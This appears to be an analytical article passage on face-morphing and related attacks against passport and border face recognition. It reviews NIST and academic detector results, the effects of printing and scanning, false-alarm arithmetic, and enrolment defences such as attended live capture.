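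More accurate matchers are still vulnerable to morphs. At a workshop in May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST showed results for five leading developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Their matchers' overall miss rates had fallen markedly in seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. NIST measures that vulnerability at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, ten times stricter than the usual setting at a border gate.

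An office that accepts photographs by post has one still picture of each applicant, often a scan of a print, with no movement, pulse or second view to examine. The office also doesn't know how many morphs to expect. Ngan and Grother write that traditional border and immigration work exposed the known cases. Those cases give little indication of how many others went unnoticed.

### The same five points for other attacks

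The table applies the five points to the attacks in the earlier sections.

| Attack | Who matches the image | Document | What a detector can examine | Effect of printing and scanning | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | Both contributors | Genuine | Often one still at the office; portrait and live image at the gate | Hides many traces but preserves the match | Unknown, presumed rare |
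| Retouched or stretched portrait | Usually its rightful owner | Genuine | Same as for a morph | Weakens traces of smoothing but preserves changed proportions | Retouching is common, deliberate evasion unknown |
| Swapped face in an application | The person who supplied the face, and perhaps the one who supplied the head | Genuine, if the office accepts the picture | Same as for a morph | Probably hides fine traces but preserves the match | Unknown |
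| New portrait in an existing document | The forger or an accomplice | Altered, so a chip check exposes it | A picture of the document, or the chip itself | May hide traces, but not from a chip check | Unknown |
| Small computed changes to a portrait | The target, or nobody | Genuine, if the office accepts the picture | Same as for a morph | Destroys very small changes, and the attack with them | Unknown |
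| Computed pattern on the face | The target, or nobody | Genuine, or none needed | Live capture | The pattern has to survive printing to work | Unknown |
| Print, screen or mask | The victim | The victim's, or none needed | Live capture, sometimes with video, depth or infrared | Printing adds traces | Varies by service |
| Injected video | The victim | The victim's, a forgery, or none needed | Video and signals from the device | Usually no printing | Unknown; vendors report growth |

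Master faces and faces rebuilt from stolen templates fall under one of the last two rows, depending on how the attacker delivers them.

A good print of the victim passes the matcher just as a morph does. At the gate, a morph is in one respect easier to detect than a mask, because a traveller using a morph shows their own face, which gives the detector a trustworthy second image.

An office that accepts only printed photos defeats many perturbations (small computed changes to the image) but makes morphs harder to detect.

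### Three manipulations through the same matchers

Researchers tested two face matchers, ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product, on retouched, morphed and face-swapped photographs. They altered passport-style portraits from two older collections, using two programs for each kind of manipulation, and compared the altered portraits with unaltered pictures. For morphs and swaps, the unaltered pictures showed the person whose hair, ears and outline remained in the altered portrait.

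Retouching lowered the similarity scores least, morphing somewhat more, and swapping most. At an FMR of 0.1%, ArcFace rejected 47.5% of the swaps and the commercial matcher rejected 20.8%. Retouching and morphing had only a moderate effect.

These figures measure matching, not detection. A matcher rejects a swap because the face is not similar enough to one person's, not because it has detected manipulation. The swap might still match the person who supplied the inner face. The match score also doesn't show whether a swap has visible faults, such as an obvious seam. The order of the three manipulations reflects how much each one changes a person's identity, and a detector of editing traces could rank them quite differently.

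The two matchers also accepted 52.5% and 79.2% of the swaps as the person whose inner face the software had replaced. Makrushin and Wolf describe face swapping as an extreme case of morphing, in which nearly all of the blended face comes from one person. A swap that matched both people would serve the same purpose as a morph, but the experiment did not test this because it compared each swap with only one of them.

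### NIST's morph results since 2020

Single-image detection of morphs barely worked in 2020. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors from three universities on morphs of varying quality. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs.

The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of one set, made with software based on the same university's published methods. Ngan and colleagues treat the result with caution, but it shows that a detector can learn to recognise the traces of a particular morphing process.

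Differential detectors missed a great many morphs at the same false-alarm rate. One of them did much better with false alarms at 10%, missing at most 16% of the morphs in each of six sets, far fewer than any single-image detector at that setting. But a passport office could hardly use a detector that flags one honest applicant in ten.

The figures had improved by August 2025, when NIST published its guidance on using morph detectors. According to the announcement, single-image detectors detected up to 100% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1% if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. For morphs made with unfamiliar software, the share could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors detected 72% to 90% across different kinds of software.

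In May 2026, Ngan cited a leading differential detector that caught about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine pictures. Biometric Update reports that she considered the best systems very close to being useful in operation, and suggested running them in the background at first, with staff investigating flagged cases afterwards.

Some recent single-image detectors handle unfamiliar morphs better, at least when the morphs are digital files. In *XSA-MAD*, Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on one collection and tested it on others. Its equal error rate (EER) was 2.92% on morphs made by one family of neural networks. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 93% of these morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. NIST's tests are harder to prepare for because they include morphs and methods that developers have never seen.

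### What survives printing and scanning

Most of these figures come from digital files, but many passport offices scan printed photographs. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) ran eight detectors on 204 genuine portraits and 5,483 morphs made by six methods, both as digital files and after printing and scanning. The detectors had been trained only on digital images. The table gives each detector's average EER over the six methods.

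| Detector | Digital files | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.06% | 7.27% |
| Inception-MAD | 9.66% | 31.25% |
| OrthoMAD | 8.70% | 32.78% |
| MADation, larger version | 11.95% | 35.59% |
| MixFaceNet-MAD | 12.83% | 36.83% |
| MADation, smaller version | 11.89% | 53.56% |
| PCA-MAD | 26.82% | 60.03% |
| FD-MAD | 5.10% | 77.51% |
| Average | 11.00% | 41.85% |

Scanning at 300 dots per inch instead of 600 changed the average by only 0.13 percentage points, and a second scanner gave averages of about 39% and 40%. The researchers used only one printer, so other printers or types of paper might do more or less damage.

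FD-MAD came second on digital files and last on scans. The printer's dots and the scanner's processing disturb the fine, regular patterns it examines in the image. Its error of 77.51% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which means it usually rated genuine photographs as more suspicious than morphs. For four of the six morphing methods, its error was 99.6% or 100%, so reversing its results would have separated those morphs almost perfectly from the genuine photographs.

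Some differences between morphs and genuine photographs therefore survived printing and scanning, but the picture changed so that a rule learned from digital files usually gave the wrong verdict. An office could not simply reverse the verdicts, because the errors for the other two methods would rise from 27.45% and 38% to 72.55% and 62%. It would need scanned examples to find out which rule works.

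The morphs still fooled face recognition after printing and scanning. At an FMR of 0.1%, ArcFace matched 70.8% to 98.4% of digital morphs to their contributors, depending on the morphing method, and 89.2% to 98.8% of the printed and scanned ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing and scanning smooths away unnatural details but keeps the broader features that identify a person. Another matcher accepted slightly fewer of some morphs after printing.

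Scanning can make some detectors flag genuine photographs as morphs and others miss morphs. In NIST's 2020 test, most detectors missed few printed morphs, but only because they classed most scanned photographs, including genuine ones, as morphs. Paulo and colleagues found that FD-MAD instead missed more morphs. An office therefore cannot assume that a detector tuned on digital files will err towards flagging scans as morphs.

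Training on scanned pictures recovers some of the lost accuracy. In one older comparison that Makrushin and Wolf cite, a method based on skin texture had an EER of 23.3% on images from one scanner and 26.1% on images from another. Neural networks trained on both digital and scanned pictures had EERs of 12.5% and 17.6%. SelfMAD++ did best in the 2026 test without training on scanned pictures. It learned from simulated faults common to many morphing methods, rather than from traces of particular programs.

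### A hundred morphs in a million applications

Suppose a passport authority receives a million applications, of which 100 contain a morph, and uses a detector as good as the one Ngan described. It finds 72 of the morphs and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine photographs, or about 10,000. If p is the share of applications that contain a morph, c the share of morphs caught, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

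pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

In this case that is 0.000072 / (0.000072 + 0.009999), or 0.7%, so about one flagged photograph in 140 is a morph. If an examiner needs five minutes for each flagged photograph, checking them all takes about 840 hours.

The authority can raise the threshold to reduce this work, but then it misses more morphs:

| False-alarm rate | Morphs found, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
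|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 56 | 3,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 21 | 100 | 17% |

The first row uses the reported rates. The other rows assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an assumption that becomes less reliable as the threshold rises.

The example also assumes favourable conditions for the authority, because this detector needs a trusted live picture of every applicant. An office that has one could put it in the passport instead of the submitted photograph. Without live pictures, the office has to rely on single-image detection for new applicants. At renewal, it can compare the submitted photograph with the applicant's earlier passport pictures, as Ngan and Grother recommend.

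Other evidence can help staff assess the alarms. Ngan and Grother suggest searching a database of earlier applicants for the suspect face. A genuine renewal photograph should match the applicant's earlier pictures with very high similarity, whereas a morph should score lower and may also match the other person in the morph. At a border, officers can take a better live picture and repeat the comparison. If the similarity is still unusually low and the passport is only a few years old, ageing is a less likely explanation.

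How rare attacks are depends on where the detector is used. If 1% of attempts at an online bank were attacks, a detector with the same error rates would catch 7,200 of the 10,000 attacks in a million attempts and raise 9,900 false alarms, so 42% of its alarms would be correct. False alarms are also easier to resolve at the bank, where the customer can often take another selfie in a few seconds, than at a passport office, where an examiner may have to search old files or summon the applicant.

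### Inherent difficulty and unfamiliar material

One explanation for these results is that morphs are inherently harder to detect than other attacks. Another is that the difficulty depends on the detector's input and training data.

Morphs seem most likely to be inherently hard to detect when the two contributors look alike. In *Face Re-morphing*, Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026) propose a differential detector that blends the passport portrait with the live picture and measures how much more the result resembles the traveller than the portrait did. They expect little change if the portrait is genuine, because both pictures already show the same person. If it is a morph, blending should reduce the other contributor's share of the face and raise the similarity.

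In the idealised geometry used earlier, this method is limited because blending raises the similarity less when the two contributors are more alike. If their embeddings are at right angles, the morph's similarity to the traveller is 0.71. Blending the morph with the live picture halves the remaining angle and raises the similarity to 0.92, an increase of 0.22. If the contributors already have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, blending raises the similarity from 0.87 to 0.97, an increase of only 0.10. For identical faces, the increase would be zero.

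Ageing causes the opposite problem. If an honest traveller's old photograph has a similarity of 0.71 to the live picture, and blending again halves the angle, the similarity rises by 0.22, just as it does for the morph. Jin and colleagues expect real networks to treat differences between two pictures of one person more leniently than this model does. But any method based on identity has to distinguish the influence of a second person from ten years of ageing, and more training data cannot fully remove the overlap between the two.

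Ngan connects morphing with the problem of twins, whom matchers also struggle to tell apart. According to Biometric Update, NIST hopes that the morphing problem "may naturally go away" if developers solve the twin problem. A matcher that could distinguish twins would also be sensitive enough to notice that a morph differs slightly from both contributors. It would still have to accept people whose own faces have changed.

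The rest of the evidence mostly suggests that the difficulty of detection depends on the detector's input and training. Bologna's detector found 95% of morphs made by a familiar method, while others found almost none. In NIST's 2025 figures, detection rates fell from as much as 100% with familiar software to well below 40% with unfamiliar software. A trusted second picture helps a great deal with unfamiliar morphs. The best differential detectors, which use one, still caught at least 72% of them.

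Detectors of other attacks also do poorly on unfamiliar material. Deepfake detectors that had performed well before were close to chance on videos from new generators, and presentation attack detection (PAD) programs that caught every attack using a familiar screen missed many attacks of undisclosed types.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used the same general-purpose models to detect morphs and to tell live faces from recordings. Morphs were easier to detect, whether or not the models had been trained for the task. The researchers suggest that general visual knowledge helps more with spotting blending faults than with spotting the subtle differences between a live face and a recording.

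Their results also depended on the training pictures. One encoder had an average error of 0.5% across four morph collections after training on one of them, and 21.8% after training on another. The collection that led to the lower error contains more varied photographs.

In this study, the same models detected morphs better than prints and screens, which suggests that morphs are not harder to detect under all conditions. The study does not prove that morphs are always easier, because printing and scanning them might have reversed the order.

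### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

SelfMAD++ had an EER of 7.27% on printed and scanned images, while NIST's example of a differential detector missed 28% of morphs. These figures measure different things. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an EER of 7.27% corresponds to missing about 28% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two results are therefore almost the same, although SelfMAD++ used one image and the differential detector used two.

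Even after this conversion, the results don't show that the detectors are equally good, because they were tested on different morphs and genuine photographs. Paulo and colleagues had only 204 genuine portraits, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about two portraits wrongly flagged, and one more or fewer would change the rate by half.

Detection rates also depend on which attacks are tested. BioLab, the biometrics laboratory at the University of Bologna, runs a benchmark whose "hard" sets contain only morphs that fooled three commercial matchers. Suppose a detector catches 95% of 600 weak morphs and 60% of 400 morphs strong enough for the hard set. It would catch 81% of all 1,000 morphs but only 60% of the hard set. A PAD test that includes masks no matcher would accept is more like the full set, so comparing its result with the hard-set result would make masks look easier to detect than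 they are.

The tests also give detectors different evidence. A PAD program may get several seconds of video, while a morph detector may get only one compressed portrait. If the PAD program does better, that may be because it had more frames, not because presentation attacks are easier to detect.

A fair comparison would use the same people and genuine pictures for every attack, and count only attacks that match at the gate's threshold. It would keep the false alarm rate the same and report results for familiar and unfamiliar attack methods separately. It would also need attackers who adapt to each detector.

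### When the office takes the photograph

An office that photographs applicants itself does not have to detect manipulation in submitted files, because morphs, retouched portraits, face swaps and computed changes to the picture all depend on the applicant supplying the image. According to NIST's announcement, the most effective defence against morphs is to keep them out of the system.

Ngan and Grother describe several ways to do this. In attended enrolment, a trained member of staff takes the applicant's picture. Because this may require long journeys, an authority can also certify photographers in town halls or post offices. They send their pictures directly and securely to the issuing office, so the applicant never handles the file.

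An unattended photo booth gives less protection, because someone could hold up a tablet that displays a morph. This is a presentation attack, which PAD might detect. On a phone, the applicant might inject the morph instead, so Ngan and Grother say that a secure app needs defences against both presentation and injection attacks. A reflection in glass, as in *Ghost Attack*, might also blend two faces in front of a trusted camera, though that study tested no live subjects.

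Live enrolment does not affect attacks at the gate. An impostor with a mask or an injected video does not need a false reference, because the mask or video imitates the person whose genuine photograph is on file. Two people who look very alike can still share an unaltered passport. After a country adopts attended enrolment, these attacks matter more than morphs for its new passports, even if single-image morph detectors perform poorly in tests.

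Old passports remain a problem for years after an authority stops accepting submitted photographs. If passports last ten years and the authority replaces a tenth of them each year, half of those in use still have submitted photographs after five years. Where a passport also stores fingerprints, border officers can check them. Offices usually collect fingerprints in person, and morphing the photograph does not alter them, so the second user of a morphed passport should fail that check.

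Gates must also accept passports from countries with different rules. Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use attended live enrolment. If 40% of a million travellers held such passports, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 6,000 people instead of 10,000.
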